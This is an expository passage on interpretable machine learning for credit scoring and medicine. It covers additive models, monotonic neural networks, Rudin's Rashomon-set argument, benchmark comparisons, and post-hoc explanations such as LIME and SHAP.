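A rule's meaning depends on the order of the rules. Rule 2 applies only to people with fewer than three late payments, so readers can't judge it on its own.

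Designers can make the learning algorithm prefer short lists by charging for each rule. Training then looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + *c* × number of rules

If *c* is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least one more case in every hundred to be included. A higher *c* gives a shorter list. The company chooses *c* in advance, based on how readable it wants the list to be, and can record that choice.

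With a short list of rules, a clerk can trace any decision in seconds to the exact rule that produced it. But the list cannot express degree. The lender's rules reject an applicant for a third late payment but ignore the second, although a real borrower's risk is unlikely to jump so sharply. Adding rules for the cases in between makes the list more realistic but harder to read.

### Additive models and the asthma rule

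People can object to a rule if they can read it. In the mid-1990s, a large project in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method learned rules, and on one dataset it produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

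The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but they had surely learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network might have advised sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could simply change the sign of the asthma weight.

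Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted an additive model. It replaces each straight-line term in logistic regression with a curve:

ln(odds) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ might be age and *f*₁ the curve that turns age into an amount of risk. The designers specify only that each input has its own curve and that the model adds the results, so the shape of each curve isn't fixed beforehand.

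The researchers fitted the curves by gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, but they let each tree for a curve use only one input. The trees for age add up to a single curve, so there is one graph per input however many trees are used. They repeated the training on 100 random resamplings of the data and used the spread of the results to draw error bars on each graph.

Such a model cannot represent interactions between inputs. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) proposed adding a small number of terms of the form *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), each of which a person can read as a heat map. The software fits the single-input curves first, then ranks every possible pair of inputs by how much of the remaining error it explains. For the pneumonia data, the final model kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, bringing the total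 to 56 graphs. Microsoft now distributes a model of this kind as the explainable boosting machine.

The asthma graph immediately showed the old pattern, in which asthma appeared to reduce the risk of death. Two other graphs looked suspiciously similar. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to reduce the risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the neural network from the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning method had produced no rules about them.

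Doctors can repair an additive model by deleting or redrawing one of its curves. Because the software centres each curve to average zero over the training patients, deleting one does not change the average prediction. If the model were instead retrained without the asthma input, other inputs, such as wheezing, might absorb part of the pattern and hide it again.

The graphs showed that asthma appeared to be protective, but explaining why required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics. For chest pain and lung disease, Caruana and colleagues had only a suspected explanation, and they recommended further investigation before anyone edited those terms. They could identify the terms to investigate by reading the model, which was not possible with the neural network.

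Other graphs raised questions about the data. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, a range in which the dataset turned out to contain no patients. Hospital staff had apparently treated such rates as normal, and the dataset recorded them as zero. The age curve was flat until 50, climbed steeply from 66 to 90, jumped at 67 and 86, and dropped after 100. The researchers thought the jump at 67 might reflect retirement, which affects activity and health insurance, and they attributed the drop after 100 to the tiny number of patients that old.

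An additive model's graphs show in full how it makes predictions. Each input affects the prediction only through its own curve and any chosen pairs it belongs to, and a reader can add up a patient's terms by hand. About 11 per cent of the pneumonia patients died. For a patient with a similar risk of 10 per cent, a term that adds one point to the log-odds raises the risk to about 23 per cent. The model cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once.

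A model made of readable parts can still be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built one with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Each term can be drawn as a graph, but nobody could examine that many, so they showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. For one patient, with a 93 per cent predicted chance of returning, the six included 19 hospital stays in the past year and large doses of an antibiotic. Together the six terms add 1.49 to the log-odds, but moving from the average risk of 8.9 per cent to 93 per cent takes about 4.95, so more than two-thirds of the increase comes from terms the reader doesn't see.

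### Monotonic networks and NeuroDecision

In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana returned to the drop in risk after age 100 and removed it by requiring the age curve never to fall, which is a monotonic constraint on one curve. Equifax applies the constraint to every input of a neural network, which has no separate curves to inspect. *Integrating statistical rigor and domain expertise with Responsible AI*, by White, Boardman and colleagues, reports that Equifax applied for its first patent on the method, NeuroDecision, in March 2015 and has sold products based on it since 2018.

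Suppose the lender uses a small network with three inputs (late payments, debt and account age) and two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂. S is the squeezing function from logistic regression.

*h*₁ = S(1 − late)

*h*₂ = S(−4 − 5 × debt + 0.5 × age)

*z* = −1 + 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂

A path is a route from an input through the hidden units to the result. Multiplying the weights along each path gives −1 × 2 = −2 for late payments, −5 × 3 = −15 for debt and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for account age. More late payments or more debt can therefore only lower *z*, and older accounts can only raise it.

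If training had also connected late payments to *h*₂ with a weight of +1, that path's product would be 1 × 3 = 3, which has the wrong sign. For someone with the applicant's debt and account age, a first late payment would still lower *z* by 0.25, but a fourth would raise it by 0.55. An analyst who tried only the first late payment would miss the problem.

Equifax reverses harmful inputs before training so that a higher value is always better. Every path should then have a positive product, and the company calls a path whose product falls below zero a negative path. The reason for removing negative paths comes from calculus. The slope of the result with respect to an input is a sum over all its paths:

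slope = Σ (product of the path's weights × slopes of the units on it)

The squeezing functions always slope upwards, so only the weights can make a term negative. If no path has a negative product of weights, the sum cannot be negative for any applicant, even one unlike anyone in the training data.

To impose this, Turner, Jordan and Joshua (2020), in *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks*, an Equifax patent, add a penalty to the error that training minimises:

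error + *λ* × penalty for the most negative path

The number *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. If training ends with a negative path, the software raises *λ* and trains again. If the predictions are too inaccurate, it lowers *λ*. It accepts the network only when every path passes and the error is below a set limit.

*Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment* (Turner and McBurnett, 2021), a patent that goes back to the 2015 application, describes an older method, which checks the slopes across a sample of consumers and removes inputs or units until all the slopes have the right sign. This establishes the property only for the sample, whereas the path rule establishes it for every consumer. However, the path rule also excludes some networks in which stronger positive paths would always have outweighed a weak negative one. FICO's software, as its *Trusted AI* describes it, restricts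 the sign of individual weights and re-estimates the direction of each hidden unit after every round of training.

### One applicant's reason codes

In an unconstrained network, the best value of an input can lie anywhere in its range and can differ from one applicant to the next. Turner and colleagues consider it impractical to search for it separately for millions of consumers. In a monotonic network the best value is always one end of the range, so the software can calculate a reason code directly:

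gap = *f*(applicant's data with one input at its best value) − *f*(applicant's actual data)

With two late payments, debt at 0.4 and accounts six years old, the miniature network gives *h*₁ = 0.269, *h*₂ = 0.047 and *z* = −0.32, a 42 per cent chance of repayment. The lender changes one input at a time:

| Input | Actual value | Best value | *z* after the change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
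| Debt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Account age | 6 | 8 | −0.10 | 0.22 |

Late payments come first, then debt, then account age. These gaps accurately describe the network that produced the score, but an explanation from a stand-in model may not. When McBurnett and colleagues used a logistic regression to explain a NeuroDecision network, 95 per cent of the reason codes it returned differed in content or order from the network's own.

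Yet the same network can give different lists of reasons, depending on how the gap is calculated. In *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, McBurnett and Turner (2019) calculate it as above, leaving the other inputs at the applicant's own values. One version in Turner and McBurnett's patent sets the other inputs to their best values instead. The two calculations agree in a logistic regression. In the miniature network, the patent's version gives 1.14 for debt, 0.92 for late payments and 0.69 for account age, so debt becomes the main reason. This is because debt and account age share a hidden unit, and having little debt helps an applicant more if their accounts are old.

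The order of the reasons matters in the United States because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies to disclose up to four key factors in order of importance. Different calculations can order the factors differently for the same model, so Equifax's promise that reasons come from "exactly the same model" as the score doesn't determine their order. A company that wants its letters to be checkable has to record which calculation it used.

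A correct reason can also be hard to use. One consumer in the paper by McBurnett and colleagues lost the most points for the number of debts in collection, which is easy to understand. The fourth reason was the percentage of the consumer's accounts held with credit unions, and the reason code doesn't show why that should lower a score.

### What monotonicity rules out

Equifax has evidence that unconstrained models do produce illogical scores. McBurnett and colleagues trained two networks, one constrained and one not, to predict missed payments on subprime car loans, using the same 56 inputs and a sample of 200,000 American consumers. The unconstrained network gave higher scores to people who owed larger overdue amounts. The researchers attribute this to overlap between inputs, which can lead training to give one input the wrong sign while others compensate.

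The company found similar faults in a trial with three years of loan data from Sabadell, a Spanish bank, supervised by the Bank of Spain. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) reports that in some cases an unconstrained model raised a customer's score for spending more days in default. NeuroDecision behaved correctly for every customer in the data. Its training guaranteed that result, so the trial is better evidence that unconstrained models have faults than that people can read NeuroDecision. Equifax nevertheless describes monotonic models as "fully explainable". A network with 56 inputs and many hidden units would fail Lipton's standard of simulatability however well it behaved. People can rely on the direction in which each input moves the score, but they need software to calculate by how much.

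The constraint also excludes some relationships that are real. Borrowers who use about 10 to 20 per cent of their credit-card limit default least often, and those who use less or more default more often. A monotonic network cannot represent this U shape with one input. Equifax splits it in two:

lower part = min(utilisation, 10)

higher part = max(utilisation, 10)

A borrower at 5 per cent has values of 5 for the lower part and 10 for the higher part, and one at 60 per cent has values of 10 and 60. In the network, increases in the lower part can count for the borrower and increases in the higher part against. This works if an analyst has spotted where the trend reverses and split the input there. When no such treatment produces a steady trend, Turner and McBurnett's method removes the input.

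Categories such as "private tenant" and "living with parents" have no natural order, so Equifax ranks them by their average effect in a logistic regression and requires the network to keep that ranking for every applicant. The network therefore could not represent a pattern in which living with parents was a good sign for young applicants and a bad one for middle-aged applicants.

McBurnett and Turner later relaxed the rule by grouping overlapping inputs into concepts, such as the number of satisfactory payments reported, and requiring only each concept, not every input within it, to be monotonic. The model can then use more inputs. However, the reason codes become less specific because they are given for concepts rather than individual inputs. An input within a concept may also move the score in an unexpected direction.

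### FICO's sparse network

FICO limits how many inputs each hidden unit in a neural network may use, so that people can write down what the unit means before anyone applies for a loan. In the method described in FICO's *Deep Dive*, training adds a penalty to the error, equal to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many small weights to zero. A unit left with one or two inputs is "resolved". For every other unit, the software trains a new network with the same penalty to reproduce the unit's output from its inputs, and repeats this until every unit is resolved.

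Nalborski (2025), in *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, explains how FICO describes these units in sentences. The function in each unit flattens out at both ends, so beyond a certain point a larger input hardly changes the output. Nalborski therefore assigns each input's contribution one of three states, −1, 0 or 1. An analyst can write a reason for each of the 3² = 9 combinations in a unit with two inputs, but a unit with six inputs has 3⁶ = 729, which Nalborski considers more than any person could handle.

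The sample reasons for a unit that combines credit age with the number of debts of $500 or more in collection run roughly as follows:

| | High credit age | Typical credit age | Low credit age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few collections** | Few collections and high credit age | Few collections | One offsets the other |
| **Typical number** | High credit age | Both typical | Low credit age |
| **Many collections** | One offsets the other | Many collections | Many collections and low credit age |

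Each "offset" cell needs two wordings, depending on which input is stronger, so the nine combinations take eleven sentences.

The final score still adds up all the hidden units, but a refusal letter has room for only three or four reasons. In Nalborski's example, the values of the six units multiplied by their weights are 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1. The three largest in absolute size are −3.2, 2.3 and 1.2. The software looks up the current state of those three units and returns the sentence prepared for each.

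In this example, the three selected terms add up to 0.3, but all six add up to −0.3, so someone who saw only the three reasons would get the direction of the total wrong. FICO therefore does more than pick the largest terms. Nalborski's training method concentrates learning on a limited number of units for each case, so that the terms left out matter less.

The lender also has to check the sign of each term. In the example, a high score means a high risk of default. If positive terms raise that score, the largest term in absolute value, −3.2, counted in the applicant's favour and cannot be a reason for refusing her. The lender would have to leave it out and report the terms 2.3 and 1.2, and perhaps 0.2, which barely affected the score.

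FICO's network with one hidden layer has the same form as an additive model with pairwise terms, because each hidden unit depends on at most two inputs and the output adds the units together. An analyst could draw each unit as a heat map, which would show more than a written description does. In the deeper networks that FICO builds by repeatedly resolving units, later units combine earlier ones, so more than two of the original inputs can interact. Each unit is still simple to describe, but the description may refer to other units rather than to facts about the borrower.

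### A design template from Wells Fargo

These techniques restrict different things, and a bank choosing between them needs a way to compare them. Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, two model-risk specialists at the American bank Wells Fargo, writing in a personal capacity, drew up a template of properties. It asks whether a model

- adds up separate effects;
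- uses few inputs or components;
- has effects that are linear, smooth or monotonic;
- has effects that people can plot;
- combines inputs into weighted sums, and if so, how few inputs each sum contains;
- divides the cases into segments, and if so, how many.

For most properties, four stars mean the model has the property automatically, three mean designers can easily impose it, two mean they can impose it roughly, and one means they cannot impose it. Sudjianto and Zhang then give each type of model an overall rating for how well people can understand a single case (local) and the model's behaviour as a whole (global).

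| Model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models, including logistic regression | 4 | 4 |
| Additive model | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GAMI-Net, a neural network in additive form with pairs | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| ExNN, a network that adds curves of weighted sums of inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 2.5 |
| SIMTree, a tree with a curve of a weighted sum at each end point | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sparse network of on-off units | 4 | 2.5 |

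The researchers rated the models themselves, including some they had helped to invent, and did not test the ratings on readers. The separate rows are more useful than the totals. GAMI-Net gets only two stars for monotonicity, although people can plot its effects. NeuroDecision guarantees the direction of each input's effect but has no separate curve for each input. A bank that cares most about never rewarding a missed payment might reasonably choose a different model from a hospital that wants to discover patterns like the asthma one.

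The template has no row for uncertainty, even though the error bars on Caruana's age curve helped the researchers decide which bumps to take seriously. More recent work at Equifax and Kennesaw State University does address uncertainty. White and colleagues mention patents on confidence intervals and on the significance of an input in an individual case.

The sparse network in the last row of the table uses on-off units, like the lender's neural network. As long as the same units are on, the network only multiplies and adds, so it reduces to a linear formula like the lender's, and borrowers who switch on the same units share a formula. Sudjianto and Zhang trained such a network, with two layers of five units, on a sample of 16,000 mortgage records, half of them defaults. Ten units allow 1,024 on-off patterns, but the data produced 62, and 14 of those covered either a single record or records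 that all had the same outcome.

They merged the 62 groups into three without losing accuracy and fitted one formula to each. The largest group held 85 per cent of the records, a mixture of defaults and non-defaults. The second-largest was 90 per cent defaults, and the smallest was 85 per cent non-defaults. An analyst can read all three formulas, but the original network is still needed to determine which one applies to a borrower. To avoid this, the researchers also built a smaller network with a single layer of three units. Because the merging takes place after training, it simplifies a finished model instead of fixing its form in advance.

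The three formulas also showed that as the forecast looked further ahead, the predicted chance of default rose for strong borrowers but fell for weak ones, because weak borrowers who had survived longer were less likely to fail. Sudjianto and Zhang regard both effects as consistent with credit theory, but a network with a monotonic constraint could have represented only one of them, because its predictions would have had to move in the same direction for every borrower.

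## Whether readable models are less accurate

Every restriction on a model's form, whether in a scorecard or a monotonic network, rules out some patterns. If those patterns help to predict who will repay, the company makes more wrong decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many important decisions the loss of accuracy is close to zero.

### Rudin's argument

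Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018 preprint, published in a journal in 2019) that people need to be able to find a model's mistakes when it influences bail, parole or medical treatment. In her view, explanations added after training are not enough because they never match the black box perfectly, so people should be able to see how the model itself works. She says a readable model allows this and usually predicts as well as a black box if the data are structured, which means they form a table whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of late payments. She concludes that a company should have to justify using a black box for a high-stakes decision.

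Rudin suggests two rules that lawmakers could adopt. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would make companies report how accurate readable methods were on the same task.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. From data on Broward County, Florida, a learning algorithm called CORELS produced this rule list for predicting an arrest within two years:

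1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that short CORELS rule lists averaged 66.5 per cent accuracy over ten test samples, while COMPAS averaged 66.0 per cent. The results varied by nearly two points from sample to sample, so the two were about equally accurate. Both wrongly flagged black people much more often than white people.

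The COMPAS comparison shows that courts don't need a secret score, but it doesn't test a rule list against a strong neural network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin suspects that people could read it if its owner published it. Her credit example comes closer to such a test. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

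Models with many inputs also lose accuracy in use because of data-entry errors, which a test on clean data would miss. If clerks make a mistake in 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

### The Rashomon set

Why should a short list of rules ever match a much more complicated model? The statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model *f*, within some class of models, whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

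error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + *θ*

If the invented lender's best model misclassifies 20 per cent of past borrowers and *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21 per cent. Rudin reasons that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that are simple enough to read.

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr calculate how likely a set of simple models is to include a good one, using an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample from 100,000 complex ones. If 1 per cent of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is almost certain to include a good one. If 0.1 per cent are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models. Real simple models are not a random sample, so the researchers also prove a version of the result that instead requires every complex model to have a simple one close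 to it.

The set tends to be large when the outcome is noisy, meaning that much of it depends on chance rather than on the inputs. Two borrowers with identical files may fare differently because one of them loses a job, and no model can tell them apart. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how this noise leads analysts to simpler models. If a model is wrong about 10 per cent of cases and a random 20 per cent of the outcomes are then flipped, it becomes wrong about 26 per cent. The variance of its errors, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes performance on past data a worse guide to performance on new data. Analysts notice this when they test their models, so they switch to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the decision trees chosen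 by standard tests were shallower. The researchers also found, on 19 datasets, that a larger share of the models in a simpler class is close to the best, and they proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions.

The argument therefore holds only if the outcome is noisy and a class of simple models can approximate the complex class. A company can't check directly whether both conditions hold, because that depends on how models would perform on all future cases. But Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect test. If several standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large and a readable model is worth searching for. Noise also depends on what the company knows. If a lender buys detailed records of its applicants' spending, the outcome becomes less noisy, which may weaken the case for a simple model.

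### Credit and insurance

Equifax's trial in the Spanish regulatory sandbox, where firms test products under official supervision, compared six kinds of model on Sabadell's consumer loans. Equifax gives the improvement of each over logistic regression on loans from a later period:

| Model | Improvement over logistic regression |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting | 3.5% |
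| XGBoost with monotonic constraints | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision, Equifax's monotonic network | 2.0% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 1.9% |
| Random forest, an average of many decision trees | 1.3% |

Equifax does not say what these percentages measure. It attributes the small gains to a logistic regression that was already strong and to inputs that had a nearly linear relationship with default. It says other projects showed larger gains.

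Monotonicity lowered XGBoost's performance by 0.9 points and did not lower the neural network's. But a monotonic network is still hard to read, and logistic regression, the only model compared in the table that a person could work through by hand, performed worst. Equifax estimates that NeuroDecision would have cut the bank's refusal rate by 25 per cent, for example from 20 applicants in every 100 to 15, without exceeding the risk the bank was willing to take. Equifax sells NeuroDecision, so it has an interest in that figure. If the estimate is right, a 2 per cent statistical gain can change many decisions, which counts against logistic regression.

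In insurance the differences were smaller still. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) predicted the number of claims on 163,212 Belgian motor policies. Their model adds up seven curves that each use one input and five terms that each combine two. A small neural network learns each curve or term, and an actuary can plot it. The model's error was 0.3788, on a measure that penalises giving a low probability to what happened, compared with 0.3795 for an ordinary neural network, 0.3798 for gradient boosting and 0.3803 for the industry's traditional linear model.

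The readable model outperformed the neural network by less than 0.2 per cent, on one test sample, in a comparison run by the readable model's inventors. It is safer to conclude that the choice of model hardly mattered for these policies. The Rashomon argument predicts this result, because whether a driver has an accident in a given year is largely chance.

### Benchmarks on other tables

Results vary far more across a wider range of data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested readable models against XGBoost and a neural network on six datasets, and the table below shows three of them. The first two columns show prediction error, so lower is better. The third shows how often a model ranks a person with diabetes above a person without it, so higher is better.

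| Model | Bike hire | Californian house prices | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.825 |
| Explainable boosting machine, single inputs only | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.829 |
| Explainable boosting machine, with pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.831 |
| Koike's model, 15 simple surfaces | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.824 |
| Better of the two black boxes | 40.6 | 0.469 | 0.824 |

For diabetes, a company could choose almost any model in the table with little loss of accuracy. For bike hire, the linear model's error is more than three times that of the better black box, and the error of the additive model with pairs is about a fifth higher. The additive model with pairs matched or slightly beat the better black box on four of the six datasets and was less accurate on the other two. Koike ran XGBoost at its default settings, so a tuned version might have done better.

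The fourth row matters because Koike doubts that people can really read the third. The curves and surfaces of an explainable boosting machine are often so jagged that experts cannot check them against what they know of the field. Koike's model allows only smooth single humps or hollows, which are much easier to check, but its error on house prices is 27 per cent higher. The most accurate additive models are therefore not the most readable, and a company that cites the accuracy of one should not claim the readability of the other.

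Simple models sometimes fail badly. In *XNNTab* (2025), which scores models from 0 to 1 on seven datasets, logistic regression was only 0.015 behind XGBoost on one dataset, but on another it scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974. A decision tree scored 0.932 on that second dataset. On a third, XGBoost scored 0.638, the tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses "simple" for any model that fits on a sheet of paper, including additive models and carefully optimised trees. She agrees that straight-line models are often too crude, so she would not count logistic regression's failures against her position.

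### Tabular foundation models

Most of the evidence for Rudin's view predates tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once, usually on millions of artificial tables, and that customers then apply to their own tables. Developers generate the artificial tables from random chains of cause and effect, so the network learns in advance to recognise many kinds of relationship. The lender would give the network several thousand past loans with their outcomes, plus a new application, and it would return a probability in one pass without further training.

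In 2025, tuned gradient boosting and conventional neural networks were still near the top of *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets. By 16 November 2026, foundation models led it. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the French company Neuralk-AI, ranks the company's Seldon model, which has 213 million weights, fourth among 109 entries, behind three other foundation models. On the benchmark's eight finance datasets, Seldon placed in the top three on six and first on two, including a well-known set of credit records.

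TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains that a difference in Elo translates into the chance that one model beats another. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a score of 1,866 for TabPFN-3.5 and 1,631 for its predecessor, so the newer model should win about 79 per cent of comparisons. However, it might win each one by a margin too small to be of much use to a lender.

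Xiaomi's *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) reports the gaps between models on the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a quantity. On average, the best foundation model was 1.6 per cent behind the top result on each dataset, tuned and combined gradient-boosting models were 8 to 9 per cent behind, and a linear model was 40 per cent behind. The linear model is a weak example of a readable model, and the table leaves out stronger ones, additive models with curves such as explainable boosting machines. These have mostly done about as well as gradient boosting, which has now fallen behind foundation models. The gap between readable models and the most accurate ones has therefore probably reopened, by several per cent of error on average.

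How far it has reopened for lending is less clear. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems and never could, because chance limits how accurate any model can be. That limit still applies to loan defaults, and Seldon's first place on a set of credit records doesn't show that it won by a useful margin. Lenders also use last year's borrowers to predict defaults among next year's. On a second benchmark, Seldon ranked second of 42 entries when the test cases were a random sample, but fourth overall once the benchmark included datasets split by time or by group.

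One of Neuralk-AI's artificial tests shows how the Rashomon argument can fail even when data are noisy. Each case has eight yes-or-no inputs, the outcome depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even, and 5 per cent of the outcomes are flipped at random. Seldon reached 95.4 per cent accuracy, the highest possible. An additive model could do no better than guess, even if it included pairs of inputs, because one or two inputs are no help in predicting the outcome without the rest. Few business problems are like this, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models generally lose accuracy when outcomes depend mainly on combinations of many inputs.

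Foundation models may also make readable models easier to build. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that takes a table as input and produces the curves of an additive model in one pass. A company would make its decisions with these curves, which its staff can plot and check without needing to understand the network that produced them.

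### Images, speech and free text

Rudin's claim about equal accuracy does not extend to photographs, recordings and prose. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so a formula with one weight per pixel would be useless as well as unreadable. Tasks using such data also involve little chance, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more capable model can keep improving until it is nearly always right. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language.

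She thinks designers need not give up on readability there. Her 2018 paper describes a network for identifying birds that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was based on. A person can see which comparisons decided the answer, but an ordinary neural network still calculates how similar two heads are. A lender that wanted to use the free text in loan applications would have the same difficulty. A language model could turn each applicant's text into a few named inputs for a scorecard, but nobody could read how the model had arrived at them.

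### What readability costs a lender

Readable models take more work to build. An analyst has to decide which constraints make sense for the business, prepare meaningful inputs and often solve a harder mathematical problem. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to construct a medical scoring system by hand. Software now does part of this work, and CORELS finds the best rule list for the Florida data in under a minute. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods that explicitly search for short models take significantly longer to train. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build readable models.

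Some of that work improves accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, using records that went back to the nineteenth century, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on any given version of the data. Engineers who could read the models spotted errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm had. Benchmarks cannot measure this gain because they keep the data fixed.

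A small gap in accuracy may still cost a large lender a lot of money. Suppose a lender decides a million applications a year, earns $500 on each loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on each default. A black box that is one percentage point more accurate than the readable model gets 10,000 more decisions right. If all of these are avoided defaults, the lender gains $50 million a year. If all are loans to borrowers who repay but whom the readable model would have refused, it gains $5 million. With an even split, it gains $27.5 million.

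The extra point of accuracy could also lose money. Suppose the black box approves 12,000 more good borrowers, at a profit of $500 each, and 2,000 more who default, at a loss of $5,000 each. It makes 10,000 more correct decisions, but the lender earns $6 million more and loses $10 million more, leaving it $4 million worse off. Accuracy counts rejecting a good borrower and approving one who defaults as equal mistakes, so a lender should compare models by the money each would have made on a later year's loans.

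For a small lender with 10,000 applications a year instead of a million, the even split is worth $275,000, roughly the cost of one or two analysts. The lender could give that up to keep its promise. At the large lender, someone would have to defend a choice that appears to cost $27.5 million every year, while the errors analysts catch by reading the model are much harder to include in a budget.

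## Explanations computed after training

A lender unwilling to give up $27.5 million a year can use the more accurate black box and add software that explains each decision afterwards. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) notes that lenders have widely adopted two such methods, LIME and SHAP, to interpret black-box credit models. A third method, the counterfactual explanation, shows an applicant what would have changed the result. All three can work just by running the model on different inputs, unlike methods that inspect a network's internal activity.

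### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the model near one applicant with a formula that people can read. The software makes many altered copies of her application, runs the model on each, and gives most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear formula with only a few inputs to the results, and the weights in that formula are the explanation.

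The weights depend on how much the copies differ from the original, and nothing about the applicant determines what range of differences is right. Suppose a model adds the number of late payments to five times the debt ratio, and subtracts any excess over three from the applicant's score. An applicant has two late payments and debt at 0.1 of her income, so debt would lower her score only above 0.2. If the software tries debts spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, it fits a flat line, and debt appears not to matter. If it tries debts spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 and weights them equally, the line falls by about 0.37 points for every extra tenth of income owed. In the model itself, an extra tenth subtracts nothing below 0.2 and half a point above it.

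LIME also generates its copies at random, so two runs can produce different reasons for the same refusal. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) mentions this weakness in its review of credit-risk methods.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the participants and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, often the average score.

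Suppose a model uses only income and debts, and the baseline score is 10. With the applicant's income alone the score is 20, with her debts alone it is still 10, and with both it is 40. The software adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

| Order | Income adds | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 20 |
| Debts first | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

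Income gets 20 points and debts get 10, which together account for the rise from 10 to 40. Debts change nothing alone, but they get credit because their combination with income adds 20 points, which the rule splits equally between the two. If she kept her income and her debts returned to the baseline value, she would lose 20 points, not the 10 credited to debts.

For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

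*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every group *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in *S* are set to the applicant's values. A model with 56 inputs has about 72 quadrillion possible groups, so the software either estimates the Shapley values from a sample of groups (KernelSHAP) or uses a shortcut that works only for decision trees (TreeSHAP).

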